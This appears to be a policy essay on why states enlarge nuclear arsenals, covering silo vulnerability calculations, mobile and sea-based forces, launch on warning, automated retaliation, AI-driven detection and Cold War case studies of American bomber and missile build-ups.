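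Attackers would normally aim more than one warhead at each silo. Press calculates that two warheads from an American Minuteman III missile had roughly a 79 percent chance of destroying a Russian silo in 1985 and have about a 96 percent chance today. Out of 100 silos, about 21 would have survived such an attack in 1985, but only about four would survive today. For 21 to survive today, the defender would need about 525 silos.

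For those figures, Press assumes a 335-kiloton warhead and a silo that can withstand a blast pressure of 3,000 pounds per square inch. The CEP falls from 183 metres in the 1985 case to about 120 in the modern one. Press doesn't state how reliable the missiles are, but the 1985 result fits a reliability of 80 percent. At that reliability and with the newer CEP, two warheads would succeed only about 93 percent of the time. They could not exceed 96 percent, because there is a 4 percent chance that both malfunction. Press's modern figure therefore fits an attack in which every warhead that works destroys its silo.

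The difference between 93 and 96 percent looks trivial to an attacker, but it greatly changes what the defender has to build.

| Attack on each silo | Chance that the silo is destroyed | Silos needed to keep 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Two warheads, 1985 accuracy | 79% | 100 |
| Two warheads, 120-metre CEP, 80% reliable | about 93% | about 300 |
| Two warheads, Press's modern estimate | 96% | 525 |
| Three warheads, 80% reliable, all that work succeed | 99.2% | 2,625 |

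During the Cold War, planners avoided sending a third warhead at the same target because of fratricide, in which one warhead's explosion destroys or deflects the next. Press argues that better accuracy has greatly reduced this problem and that the change has received too little attention. If Press is right, the reduction in fratricide matters more to the defender than the accuracy figures do.

Once missiles are accurate enough, silos survive mostly because the attacker's missiles break down. If A's missiles were 90 percent reliable, firing two at each silo would leave only 1 percent of the silos intact, and B would need 2,100 silos to keep 21. Silo hardness matters much less. Snyder believes that Russian and Chinese silos can withstand at most 1,500 pounds per square inch, half of what Press assumes. Snyder's estimate for a similar American warhead implies that two 80 percent reliable missiles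 would destroy such a silo about 95 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent for Press's harder silo.

A real attack may also leave more weapons intact than these calculations predict. *Would US and Russian nuclear forces survive a first strike?* (Rodriguez, 2019) cites a 2001 simulation by McKinzie and colleagues of an American attack on Russia's 360 silos. In the simulation, 720 warheads, two per silo, severely damaged all but 24 silos. Another 360 warheads severely damaged only seven more. If each warhead had been equally likely to succeed against every silo, the third round should have severely damaged most of the remaining 24, so those silos were probably harder to destroy than the rest.

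### When the attacker runs short

In the formula, the survival share stays the same however many weapons B builds. That is realistic only if A can enlarge its attack to match. Attacking 525 silos with two warheads each would take 1,050 warheads, about 60 percent of those the United States has deployed, and A would need more to attack submarine bases, airfields and command bunkers.

Suppose A can spare 400 warheads to attack B's silos, and each has an 80 percent chance of destroying its target. If B has 200 silos, A can aim two warheads at each, and eight silos survive on average. If B has 236, A can aim only one warhead at 72 of them, and 21 survive. Adding 36 silos therefore gives B 13 more surviving missiles. If A had enough warheads to aim two at every silo, the same 36 would add only one or two.

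Additional weapons are therefore most useful when they stretch the attacker's supply of warheads. Lieber and Press write in *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict* (2016) that from the mid-1960s, the number of targets and poor guidance virtually guaranteed that a superpower's attempt to disarm the other would fail. The principle still applies to large arsenals. Rodriguez cites an estimate that in 2017 Russia would have needed 900 of its 1,600 deployed warheads to destroy America's 450 silos. A small state gets much less protection this way, because a superpower could assign several warheads to each of the small state's weapons without much reducing its own supply.

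A's interceptors can run short in the same way, so they stop a smaller share of warheads as more arrive. This gives B another reason to want more surviving warheads than the formula with a fixed d implies.

Accurate conventional missiles could give the attacker a much larger supply of weapons. Snyder calculates that an American Tomahawk cruise missile that burrows into the ground before exploding could destroy a missile in a Russian or Chinese silo if it landed within about nine metres of the silo's centre. Since Tomahawks reportedly land within three metres of their targets at least half the time, Snyder puts the chance of success above 99 percent, or 80 percent under the least favourable assumptions. Lieber and Press had argued that conventional weapons must hit a hardened target directly, and that bad weather or jamming could make them miss.

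Snyder's calculation is more detailed, but it leaves out air defences and assumes that the missile works. Cruise missiles could also take more than an hour to reach silos far inland, and Snyder accepts that an attack large enough to cover many silos would be hard to hide. They would therefore add more to an attack during a long conventional war than to a surprise strike. Whether A can keep buying missiles as fast as B digs silos depends on how much a missile and a silo each cost.

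### When one breakthrough exposes the whole force

The confidence figures assume that A finds or misses each weapon independently of the others. That would no longer be true if A discovered how B disguises its trucks.

The generals in the earlier example believe there is a one-in-five chance that A will learn to follow every truck. Suppose half of the trucks would survive if A failed, and none if it succeeded. The average survival share is then 40 percent, and by the first formula B would need about 31 missiles to land ten warheads. But however many missiles B builds, it would still have a one-in-five chance of losing them all, so its chance of landing even one warhead can never exceed 80 percent.

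Now suppose B has seven missiles on trucks and seven nuclear bombs on aircraft that move between shelters. For each kind, there is a one-in-five chance that a breakthrough exposes every weapon of that kind. Otherwise, each weapon has a 40 percent chance of reaching its target. If the two breakthroughs are independent, B has a 95 percent chance of landing at least one weapon, which is higher than any number of missiles on trucks alone could provide. Twelve weapons divided equally among three kinds would raise the chance to 97 percent.

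AI could weaken this advantage if the same software combined signals from trucks, aircraft and submarines, because one improvement might then expose all three. The attacker would still need different weapons and tactics for each, which is Press's argument for varied forces. Press adds that hunting down mobile missiles may take time, which would warn the victim that a wider attack had begun. Press also calls submarines "fail-deadly", because a breakthrough could make the safest part of an arsenal the most vulnerable without the owner noticing.

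A single survival rate for a whole arsenal also hides large differences between types of weapons. Rodriguez guessed in 2019 that nearly all American submarine warheads would survive a Russian first strike, compared with 60 to 100 percent of bomber weapons and 1 to 25 percent of missiles in silos. The submarine estimate is generous, since submarines in port are easy targets. But even if it is much too high, a hundred new warheads at sea would add far more to the surviving force than a hundred in silos.

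Shared failures can hurt the attacker too. Leitenberg (2026) includes unreliable missiles, fratricide and bias among the constraints on a counterforce attack. Bias is an error that pushes every warhead off target in the same direction. It might appear only in wartime, when missiles fly untested routes. Aiming a second warhead at the same silo would help little, because both would miss in the same way. The standard silo formula assumes no bias. The possibility of bias should make A more cautious, but B can hardly rely on it when deciding how many warheads to build.

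A failure in the command network can also affect every weapon at once. If the order to retaliate has a 10 percent chance of never getting through, and B's crews cannot fire without it, B cannot be more than 90 percent sure of landing a warhead, however many it has. Press (2019), in *NC3 AND CRISIS INSTABILITY*, estimates that even the United States probably has only a few dozen critical command sites, compared with hundreds of targets associated with its missiles, bombers and submarines. Smaller nuclear states are likely to have fewer command sites.

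### More warheads on the same missiles

The cheapest way to enlarge an arsenal is often to put more warheads on existing missiles, which planners call uploading. *Deterrence Requirements and Low-Cost Nuclear Upload Options* (Payne and Schneider, 2025) discusses this as an option for the United States. A multiple-warhead missile, often called a MIRV, can send each of its warheads to a different target. It can greatly increase the damage that a surviving force would do, but destroying the missile before launch destroys all of its warheads.

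Suppose each of B's missiles has a 10 percent chance of surviving. The table compares three forces, leaving reliability and defences aside.

| B's force | Warheads that survive on average | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 10 missiles with one warhead each | 1 | 35% |
| 10 missiles with ten warheads each | 10 | 35% |
| 100 missiles with one warhead each | 10 | about 0.003% |

Uploading raises the average tenfold but does not change the chance of total failure, because A still has only ten aim points to hit. If B counts only its warheads, it could believe it had solved its problem while it still had a one-in-three chance of being disarmed.

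Uploading also makes each missile a more valuable target. A has to use two warheads to attack a missile in a silo, whether that missile carries one warhead or ten. If both states' missiles carry ten warheads each, one of A's missiles can attack five of B's silos and perhaps destroy 50 warheads. If both states keep such missiles in silos, whichever fires first can destroy far more warheads than it uses, so each would have a reason to launch early in a crisis.

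Putting more warheads on each missile helps more after launch than before it. A surviving missile that releases ten warheads is much harder to intercept than one that releases a single warhead. Uploading, as this is called, can therefore be a sensible answer to missile defences, especially for missiles that are hard to find, but it does little to help missiles survive a first strike.

A state can also add aim points, the locations an attacker must target, without adding warheads. According to *The Case for the US ICBM Force* (Kroenig, 2018), the United States had 400 missiles in silos and kept another 50 silos ready for use. An attacker that cannot tell which silos are empty needs 900 warheads to aim two at each silo, compared with 800 if it could target only the silos with missiles. Extra aircraft shelters or decoy trucks can have the same effect. A state that fears for the survival of its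 forces may therefore need more places to put its existing weapons before it needs to build new ones.

### Numbers that outsiders cannot check

All of these calculations are illustrations, not forecasts for a real country. The Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang has built a far more detailed model of China's arsenal, but it also relies on estimates of things governments keep secret.

A government knows how many warheads it has and can choose how many it wants to land. It has some idea how reliable its own missiles are, though it may not know this well if it has tested them only a few times. It has to guess how reliable its rival's missiles are. Rodriguez quotes Lieber and Press as expecting even modern ballistic missiles to miss or fail 20 to 30 percent of the time. If two missiles attack each silo, 9 percent of the silos survive when each missile fails 30 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent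 when each fails 20 percent of the time. To keep 21 silos, B would need 233 at the higher failure rate and 525 at the lower one.

The Nautilus Institute reports that official American reliability estimates don't include the performance of the command network, and that detailed data on it are classified. So outsiders cannot calculate the overall chance that an order to fire would result in an explosion at the target.

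Precise formulas can make doubtful inputs look authoritative. In 1976 Paul Nitze, a senior American arms negotiator, used the standard silo calculations to argue that a Soviet first strike could credibly threaten America's land-based missiles. According to Snyder, other analysts quickly found that Nitze had left out important factors, and it later emerged that American officials had exaggerated what Soviet missiles could do.

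The survival share of mobile weapons is the hardest input to estimate and has the widest range of plausible values. Whether reliability is 70 or 90 percent changes the number of warheads needed by less than a third, but analysts disagree far more about survival. *The end of MAD?* (Glaser 2025) introduces a set of studies suggesting that America's prospects of limiting the damage from nuclear retaliation are "poor and declining". If that is right, a 2 percent survival share is much too pessimistic for Russia or China, though it may not be for a state with a few dozen missiles and a much stronger enemy.

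If B's generals think between 2 and 10 percent of their warheads would survive, they need between 125 and 625 to land ten on average. A government that plans for the worst case will build five times as many as one that plans for the best.

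## Why build more warheads when there are other ways to survive an attack?

Country B's generals could also raise the share of their warheads that would survive. In the formula for arriving warheads, doubling that share has the same effect as doubling the arsenal. If better hiding places raised the share from 10 to 20 percent, B could expect to land ten warheads with 63 missiles instead of 125. If B could be sure of firing everything before A's warheads arrived, it would need only 13 missiles.

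The United States faced this choice in 1981, when it wanted to protect a new ten-warhead missile, the MX, from increasingly accurate Soviet warheads. The Congressional Research Service (1981) listed options including hiding the missiles among a large number of shelters, defending them with interceptors, putting them on aircraft or small submarines, and firing them on warning of an attack. Most of these would have changed where the missiles were or when crews fired them, without adding warheads.

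*MX Missile Basing* (Office of Technology Assessment, 1981) examined eleven ways to base the MX missile and found five feasible, all with serious drawbacks. The Carter administration had planned to hide 200 missiles among 4,600 shelters, so the Soviet Union would have had to attack every shelter to be sure of destroying every missile. If the Soviets had learned which shelters were full, they would have needed to hit only 200. AI makes such secrets harder to keep, because software might detect slight differences in the traffic or heat around the full shelters.

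The shelters could also have led to a race between American shelters and Soviet warheads. The Office of Technology Assessment calculated that if the Soviets kept adding warheads at their recent rate, the United States would need 350 missiles and 8,250 shelters by 1990. Construction would take so long that Washington would have to decide how many shelters to build before it knew what the Soviets were building. The GAO, Congress's audit office, pointed out that the plan assumed Moscow would respect the limits of an arms treaty that had never been ratified. Without those limits, the Soviets could build enough weapons to defeat the plan.

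### Comparing the options

The table compares the main options for a state that already makes missiles and warheads. The entries are rough judgments because costs and skills differ widely between countries.

| Option | Cost | Speed | Technical demands | Can the rival see it? | New danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More warheads on existing missiles | Low, if there is spare fissile material | Months to years | Small, light warheads | Rarely | Each missile becomes a more valuable target |
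| More missiles in silos or on trucks | High | Years | Modest | Silos yes, trucks partly | The rival builds more too |
| Empty silos or shelters | Moderate | Years | Moving missiles in secret | Yes, but not what is inside | The rival assumes they are all full |
| Keeping trucks on the move | Moderate | Weeks, once crews have trained | Reliable radios and good roads | Partly | Accidents, theft, and movements that look like preparations to attack |
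| Submarines | Very high | A decade or more | Quiet engines and long-range radio | In port, but rarely at sea | One detection can cost many warheads |
| Tunnels and decoys | Low to moderate | Months to years | Convincing imitations | Not if they work | The rival overestimates the arsenal |
| Weapons that evade defences | High | Years | High | During tests | The rival has less warning of an attack |
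| Launch on warning | High, if the state needs new satellites and radars | Years | Dependable sensors and communications | Partly | A false alarm starts a war |
| Authority delegated to commanders | Very low | Days | Few | Only if announced | An officer launches by mistake or without permission |
| Automated retaliation | Moderate | Years | Sensors and software that almost never fail | Only if announced | A malfunction starts a war |
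| Attacks on the rival's sensors | Varies | Years of preparation | High | Not until it happens | The rival thinks a nuclear attack has begun |

Submarines are the best hiding place for states that can afford them, but they take a long time to build. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that keeping 100 MX missiles at sea on small submarines would cost about as much as the shelters, but American shipyards were already behind schedule and would probably not deliver the first submarine before 1990. Aircraft were faster to build, but keeping the missiles permanently in the air would have cost $80 billion to $100 billion in 1980 dollars over ten years. Aircraft waiting on the ground would have had to take off as soon as a warning came, and if the Soviets had destroyed the airfields, the United States would have had to fire the missiles within five or six hours or lose them.

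Missiles in tunnels deep enough to survive a direct attack would probably take several days to launch, because crews would have to dig or haul them out. That delay would be acceptable to a state that only wanted to be certain of retaliating eventually. Weapons that evade defences, such as hypersonic gliders or the nuclear-powered cruise missile Russia is developing, are no use if A destroys them on the ground.

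B could also attack the systems A uses to find B's weapons. AI Frontiers suggests that a state falling behind in AI might disrupt its rival's chip supply, corrupt its training data or sabotage its training runs. Such sabotage would have to come before the rival had trained the models that mattered, and bombing data centres would probably start a war. Attacking satellites in a crisis is dangerous too, because some support both conventional and nuclear forces. SIPRI warns that a government that lost such a satellite to a cyberattack might respond as if its nuclear forces were under attack.

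Most of the cheapest and fastest options in the table are also the most likely to cause a nuclear war by accident. A poor state in a hurry may therefore have to choose between building more weapons and making the ones it has easier to fire.

### Launch on warning

To launch on warning, a state needs satellites that detect the heat of the enemy's missiles as they take off, and radars that confirm they are coming. Its leaders then have a few minutes to decide and send the order. War on the Rocks' *Why America Has a Launch on Attack Option* defends the American version of this policy because it creates the uncertainty needed to deter a first strike, since an attacker cannot know whether its warheads will hit missiles or empty silos.

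An imperfect system would still help B. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the warning and the launch order arrive in time to save all of B's missiles, and that otherwise 10 percent survive. On average, 55 percent would survive, and B would need 23 missiles to land ten warheads, compared with 125 if it waited until after the attack to launch. But B would still have a 50 percent chance of losing 90 percent of its missiles.

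The Office of Technology Assessment thought launching on warning was technically feasible for the United States. But the president would have to be in constant contact with both the sensors and the missile crews, and no one could ever be certain the system was safe from errors or enemy interference. In 1983 a Soviet warning system falsely reported an American missile attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided that it was a malfunction and reported it as one. In January 2018 people in Hawaii received a false official alert that a ballistic missile was on its way. NTI's *The End of New START* presents a hypothetical scenario in which hackers send the same message through national warning systems, and raises the question of how the leaders of each nuclear state would react.

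According to SIPRI, Russia and the United States can launch on warning, while France has no such policy or capability. China and India typically store their warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime, so both countries would take longer to fire. A state without warning satellites cannot easily develop the ability to launch on warning as the United States can. It also may not have enough time to react if its enemy is close, as India and Pakistan are to each other.

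Launch on warning also works worst against a technically superior enemy. According to AI Frontiers, a missile fired from a submarine on a low path could travel 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes. Cyberattacks could delay or discredit the warning. Improvements in AI that help A find B's missiles would make B more inclined to launch on warning, but they could also make the warning less trustworthy.

### Delegation and automatic retaliation

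A government that expects the enemy to kill its leaders can give commanders permission to fire without them. North Korea has moved in this direction. Article 89 of its constitution, as revised in March 2026, gives Kim Jong Un command of the nuclear forces and lets him delegate the authority to use them to the nuclear forces command (Bulin, *North Koreaʼs constitution includes a mechanism for an automatic nuclear strike*). The government put the text online in November, according to *North Korea drops new constitution* (Cole, 2026).

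A separate nuclear policy law goes further. If an enemy attack endangers the command system, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately", in the translation IBTimes UK's *Launch to Whom?* printed. The same article quotes Andrei Lankov, a specialist on North Korea at Kookmin University in Seoul, who thinks the killing of much of Iran's leadership in February 2026 terrified Pyongyang. That may explain why Kim put delegation into the constitution a few weeks later, but it cannot explain the automatic strike clause, which North Korea adopted in 2022. "Automatically" could also describe a standing order that officers must carry out, rather than a launch by computer.

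The Soviet Dead Hand system, also called Perimeter, automated part of the process of ordering a retaliatory strike. By most accounts, it looked for signs of a nuclear attack and then tried to contact the Soviet General Staff. If nobody answered, it passed the authority to launch to a lower-ranking officer. Rockets could then fly over the country broadcasting the order to the missile crews. Historians still disagree about how it worked and whether Moscow ever fully deployed it. The officer was there so that a person would make the final decision, but that person would have had little way to check whether the machine was right.

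Automated retaliation can also serve an aggressor. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes an experiment with British members of parliament and the general public. In the scenario, Russia invades Estonia and threatens NATO countries with a nuclear attack if they help. Respondents found the threat more credible when Russia had automated it, and were more willing to back down. So even if B built such a system only to survive a first strike, A would have reason to fear B might use it for blackmail.

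### Would an insecure state take more risks with AI?

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania and a former Pentagon official, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) that states are more likely to use AI dangerously in their nuclear forces if they doubt that those forces would survive an attack. AI could detect an attack sooner, and it could let uncrewed submarines and bombers patrol much longer than crewed ones. But it might fail in ways nobody expects. For instance, software for detecting a nuclear attack has to learn mostly from simulations because there are no real attacks to train it on.

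A state that expects to lose its weapons within minutes might accept an unreliable automated system because it thinks the alternative is worse, while a state that trusts its submarines has little reason to take that risk. Horowitz adds that if AI speeds up conventional war, governments may fear losing before they have time to think, which would make launch on warning and delegation more attractive. He names North Korea and perhaps Pakistan as the states most likely to be tempted. American officials have shown little enthusiasm for automating nuclear decisions, and the air force general in charge of bombers said in 2016 that he wanted a crew on the new B-21.

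Militaries have only begun to use AI in nuclear systems, and Horowitz thinks it is hard to make even a weak empirical claim about the effects. There are also good reasons to expect caution, since commanders want weapons that work and leaders usually dislike giving up control over whether a war escalates.

The examples also fit another explanation. Autocrats often distrust their own soldiers, and Horowitz suggests that they may like automation because fewer people could disobey an order. North Korea is both autocratic and vulnerable, so if Kim chose to automate, that wouldn't show which of the two mattered. Pakistan would be a better test if its army trusts its own officers. Public promises don't help much either. China, France, Britain and the United States have all said that humans will control decisions to use nuclear weapons, but outsiders cannot check this, and China made its promise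 while its arsenal was far smaller than America's.

In a footnote, Horowitz raises the possibility that larger arsenals or better launchers could reduce a state's need for dangerous uses of AI. If B has 13 missiles and must fire them on warning, its leaders have only minutes to decide whether an alarm is real, whereas with 125 they can wait to see whether any warheads explode. More warheads would then make an accidental war less likely, although they would make any war more destructive. Stopping a frightened state from building more warheads could also push it towards automation.

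Warheads and riskier postures are only partial substitutes, though, because they protect against different kinds of attack. Extra missiles make it more likely that some will survive a strike on the arsenal, while advance permission to launch lets commanders retaliate if the command network is destroyed. North Korea is both delegating authority and building more weapons, as one would expect from a government that fears losing its leaders as well as its missiles.

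### When more warheads are the better choice

Building more warheads is most attractive to a state that already has the factories to make them. Han (2026), in *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine*, estimates that North Korea has 60 to 100 nuclear weapons and can produce enough fissile material for another 7 to 18 each year. Starting from 60, North Korea would take four to nine years to reach 125, the number B needs if only a tenth of its missiles survive and A has no defences. It would also need launchers for them. A fleet of quiet submarines would probably take longer and require skills that North Korea has had less chance to develop.

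Building more warheads also suits leaders who don't want to give anyone else the power to launch. Submarine commanders and truck crews may lose contact with the capital, so they need either very good communications or authority to act alone. Silos are easier to control from the capital, so a dictator who fears a coup might reasonably prefer building more of them to giving a submarine captain the power to launch. *The Standstill Conundrum* (Gottemoeller, 2021) notes that communicating with submerged submarines is much harder than with forces on land, which is one reason why Russia and China have relied more on land-based missiles.

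Building more warheads is a bad choice for a state that is short of fissile material. If B can make only two warheads a year, going from 20 to 125 would take more than 50 years. B would do better to build decoys, dig tunnels or move its existing missiles more often.

They also help less in a small country, because the attacker can bombard the whole area where trucks might be hiding. If one nuclear explosion destroyed every truck within five kilometres, and B's trucks could use only 1,000 square kilometres, about 13 explosions would cover almost all of that area, whether B had 20 trucks or 200. This tactic quickly becomes impractical in a large country. The Office of Technology Assessment found that to destroy MX missiles on aircraft that had taken off in time, the Soviets would have had to bombard the entire central United States, which would have taken many more missiles than they had.

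The hardest case is a state that fears its whole force could become visible at once. Gottemoeller, who negotiated the New START treaty for the United States, wrote in 2021 that sensors and data analysis might make all the major powers' submarines and mobile missiles detectable within 20 or 25 years. Every new missile might then be vulnerable as soon as a state deployed it. Leaders would be under pressure to fire missiles from submarines and trucks before the enemy destroyed them, as they are with missiles in silos. Gottemoeller doubts that attacking a whole force this way would be easy, and a force as large as Russia's would still strain the attacker's supply of warheads.

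AI could also change the cost-exchange ratio, which is the cost of countering a weapon compared with the cost of adding it. In an example from AI Frontiers, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, which gives the state building missiles a large advantage. If AI-assisted engineering cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000, the advantage would reverse. These prices are illustrative, but according to the article, savings of this kind should arrive by the mid-2030s. If they did, a poorer state that relied on building more weapons could bankrupt itself while becoming less safe.

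### Can poorer states afford a varied force?

Press prefers a mix of mobile and hardened weapons to a major expansion. That mix would also let a state avoid launching on warning, because leaders who don't expect to lose everything in the first half hour have less reason to assume the worst about an ambiguous warning.

For rich countries, Press recommends something like the American combination of submarines, bombers and land-based missiles. For countries with advanced technology but smaller budgets, he suggests two or three cheaper elements: attack submarines with nuclear cruise missiles, bombs stored in vaults under hardened aircraft shelters, and mobile missiles on land. They could also build more shelters than they have aircraft and move the aircraft between them.

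Keeping several kinds of nuclear weapon is sensible for a country like France or Israel, but harder for Pakistan or North Korea. Each kind needs its own bases, crews, repairs and communications, however few warheads it carries. Britain owns four ballistic missile submarines so that it can always keep one at sea. A poor state can probably afford mobile missiles and extra shelters, and perhaps some nuclear-capable aircraft. It is least likely to afford good submarines, which are the hardest weapons for an enemy to find.

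Having several kinds of weapons doesn't always remove the need for more of them either. In the earlier example, 12 weapons of three kinds were enough because each had a 40 percent chance of arriving unless a breakthrough exposed it. If steady improvements in A's tracking cut that chance to 8 percent, B would need 57 weapons, 19 of each kind, for a 95 percent chance of landing at least one. Press himself lists sufficient numbers among the requirements and warns that cutting small arsenals could make them more vulnerable. His argument against a major expansion is therefore strongest for states that already have a few hundred warheads.

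### What to look for if vulnerability is the cause

A state that fears a disarming strike should spread new warheads across many launchers, build decoys, tunnels and spare shelters, and protect its communications. It has less reason to pay for very accurate missiles, because a missile that can hit a city is enough for retaliation. A government preparing to strike first would want accurate, fast weapons that could destroy silos, and would care less whether they could survive an attack.

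| Evidence | Expected if the state fears a disarming strike | More likely if it has another motive |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers and warheads | Both grow, on many aim points | Warheads grow much faster than launchers |
| Protection | Heavy spending on hiding, moving and hardening | Weapons stay in a few exposed places |
| Accuracy | Good enough to hit cities | Good enough to destroy silos |
| Timing | Growth follows a rival's advances in finding, hitting or intercepting weapons | Growth follows a change of leader, a new ambition or a budget fight |
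| Reliance on quick launch | Falls as the surviving force grows | Stays high or rises |

No single row is conclusive. A state whose warhead count grows faster than its launcher count could be responding to missile defences. Modern guidance makes most new missiles accurate, whatever their purpose. New silos are especially ambiguous, because they give an attacker more targets but could also hold missiles for a first strike. A state that still relies on quick launch after building more warheads may fear losing its leaders, as North Korea seems to.

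*Discerning the Drivers of China's Nuclear Force Development* (Logan and Saunders, 2023) applies this method more systematically. It sets out six possible explanations for China's build-up and works out what forces each would produce. The simplest is that China wants to be able to retaliate despite improvements in American weapons and defences. A more ambitious version is that China also wants a secure arsenal to discourage the United States from intervening in a war over Taiwan. The other four are a desire for great-power status, plans to use nuclear weapons on the battlefield, bargaining between government departments, and an attempt to gain nuclear superiority. The paper then compares the predictions with China's weapons and with other evidence, such as its doctrine and how strongly it reacts to American policy.

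Several of these explanations could be true of the same government, and they often predict the same weapons. For example, a government might build mobile missiles because they can survive an attack, because they look impressive in a parade, or both. The Arms Control Association's *The Unknowns About China's Nuclear Modernization Program* cautions that the visible changes in China's forces do not clearly show what kind of arsenal it ultimately wants, or why. The timing of a buildup may be more informative, especially if officials also complain about a rival's new sensors in documents not meant for foreign readers.

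## Did fear of a first strike drive arsenal growth in the Cold War?

Motives are easier to check for the Cold War than for the present, because many secret papers are now open and some of the officials later gave interviews. Nobody was using AI to look for missiles then, but several governments believed, rightly or wrongly, that an enemy was learning to destroy or intercept their weapons. The same clues that help with a present-day build-up, together with the secret papers, give four tests of whether that belief made an arsenal grow:

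1. Timing: did growth follow news of the danger, allowing for the years it takes to build missiles?
2. Documents: did decision-makers worry about vulnerability in papers they expected to keep secret?
3. Weapons: could the new forces survive an attack?
4. Rival explanations: would prestige, the interests of armed services and arms factories, a wish to strike first or a wish to coerce others fit the evidence better?

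Bureaucratic interest is especially hard to rule out as a cause of arsenal growth, because almost any build-up benefits somebody in a ministry or a factory. Friedman, Preble and Fay (2013) of the Cato Institute argue that America's combination of bombers, land-based missiles and submarines grew out of competition between the armed services, and that the second-strike argument for it came afterwards.

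The table shows how many warheads the three countries had. The American figures from 1962 onwards come from the US government's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2014). The Soviet and British figures for 1962 come from *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, published by the Indian campaign group CNDP. All the other figures come from Atomic Archive's *Nuclear Warhead Stockpiles*.

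| Year | United States | Soviet Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | 2,422 | 200 | 10 |
| 1962 | 25,540 | 3,322 | 205 |
| 1965 | 31,139 | 6,144 | 271 |
| 1975 | 27,519 | 19,235 | 500 |
| 1985 | 23,368 | 38,582 | 350 |

The Soviet numbers are outside estimates. All the totals include short-range weapons for battlefields and air defence, which would have been little use for retaliating against a distant enemy's cities.

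### American bombers on the ground

In the early 1950s the United States relied on bombers parked at a small number of airfields. In 1951 the Air Force asked RAND how well the bombers would survive an atomic attack. Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues (1954), in *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases*, compared possible bases by their distance from targets, supplies and the places an enemy could attack from, and considered how many bombers the United States would probably lose on the ground. The same year, Wohlstetter and Hoffman warned in *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960* that the defences planned for the 1950s would be useless against intercontinental missiles, which would arrive with almost no warning.

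RAND's *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956) examined many possible Soviet attacks. Although it generally assumed more modest Soviet forces than American intelligence did, it found that a well-planned surprise attack could prevent any sizeable retaliation. Official war games had been more reassuring, largely because their designers assumed that warning would come, even though a real enemy would try to fly under or around the radars.

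RAND recommended about fifty measures, including extending radar coverage to the south, keeping more aircraft ready to take off, preparing spare airfields and building shelters. Shelters seemed worthwhile because early missiles were inaccurate. Together, the measures would have cost about 5 percent of planned spending on the bomber force and its defences. RAND rejected the idea that the Air Force could solve the problem by "merely multiplying the number of bombers", and did not study how large the force should be.

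Much of what followed was meant to protect nuclear forces from a first strike. Norris and Cochran (1997), in *US-USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces*, estimate that for most of the Cold War about 30 percent of American bombers were on alert, ready to be in the air within about 15 minutes. The United States also began sending missile submarines to sea in 1960 and soon started putting missiles in hardened silos.

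The American stockpile also grew enormously in the same years, but most of the growth was in weapons that did not help the United States retaliate. The next table uses the *Table of US Nuclear Warheads* from the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group. The NRDC's totals differ from the government's, partly because the government counted in the middle of the year.

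| End of year | Long-range missile warheads, land and sea | Bomber weapons | All strategic weapons | Non-strategic weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | 0 | 2,200 | 2,200 | 857 |
| 1957 | 0 | 4,200 | 4,200 | 2,244 |
| 1959 | 6 | 7,000 | 7,006 | 8,462 |
| 1961 | 144 | 6,730 | 6,874 | 17,237 |
| 1963 | 795 | 6,303 | 7,098 | 21,151 |

The number of U.S. strategic weapons, those meant for the Soviet homeland, more than tripled between 1955 and 1959. It then stopped increasing, just as the first Soviet intercontinental missiles were entering service. If fear of a first strike had been driving the growth, the number should have kept rising. Instead, missiles in silos and submarines began to replace bomber weapons, while the United States added more than 12,000 non-strategic weapons in four years.

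The American target list explains the strategic build-up better than fear of a first strike does. The first unified American war plan, for 1962, had 1,043 aim points, according to declassified histories described in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009). The high command wanted at least a 75 percent chance of delivering a weapon to its target. Planners averaged 85 percent, which required more weapons. By the end of 1961, the United States had between six and seven strategic weapons for every aim point.

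Vulnerability did have some effect on the number of warheads. Norris and Cochran estimate that each bomber on alert carried about 22 nuclear weapons, because the Air Force wanted to get as many as possible into the air before an attack could destroy them. But they also give other reasons for the large stock of bombs. For example, each early bomb had only one yield, so planners wanted several types for different targets. In the 1950s, fear of a first strike changed how the United States kept its bombers much more than how many warheads it built.

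### The missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket designed to carry a warhead to the United States. American officials and journalists soon predicted a "missile gap", in which the Soviet Union would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles before the United States could catch up. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the issue in 1960. In March 1961, two months after taking office, he asked Congress to pay for more missile submarines and for the capacity to build Minuteman missiles faster.

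The missile gap did not exist. From the summer of 1960, American Corona satellites could photograph the whole of the Soviet Union, and by September 1961 intelligence analysts had cut their estimate of Soviet missile launchers to between 10 and 25. Soviet bombers were even more vulnerable than American ones had been. In *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (2015), Austin Long and Brendan Green quote the RAND analyst Andrew Marshall, who had access to secret intelligence and wrote in 1960 that the bombers were "just sitting ducks" because the Soviets needed six to eight hours just to load them.

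The United States had feared a disarming strike, but it was better placed than the Soviet Union to carry one out. Long and Green report that in 1961 Kennedy had officials draft a plan for a first strike because satellite photographs showed that the Soviets had no working missile force.

The timing and the documents support the view that fear of a missile gap drove the first American orders. The gap was at most a pretext for the later orders, because the build-up continued after reconnaissance photographs had shown that there was no gap. The United States had 144 warheads on long-range missiles at the end of 1961 and more than 1,550 three years later. The Air Force had wanted several thousand Minuteman missiles, and McNamara's eventual figure of 1,000 was partly a political compromise.

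Wohlstetter (1974) compared American forecasts of Soviet forces with what the Soviets actually deployed and found that, after the missile gap, the forecasts were usually too low. This counts against the argument by critics of the arms race that the missile gap was typical, and that the United States regularly overestimated future Soviet forces and then built too much in response. It also makes it hard to blame exaggerated forecasts for American decisions later in the 1960s.

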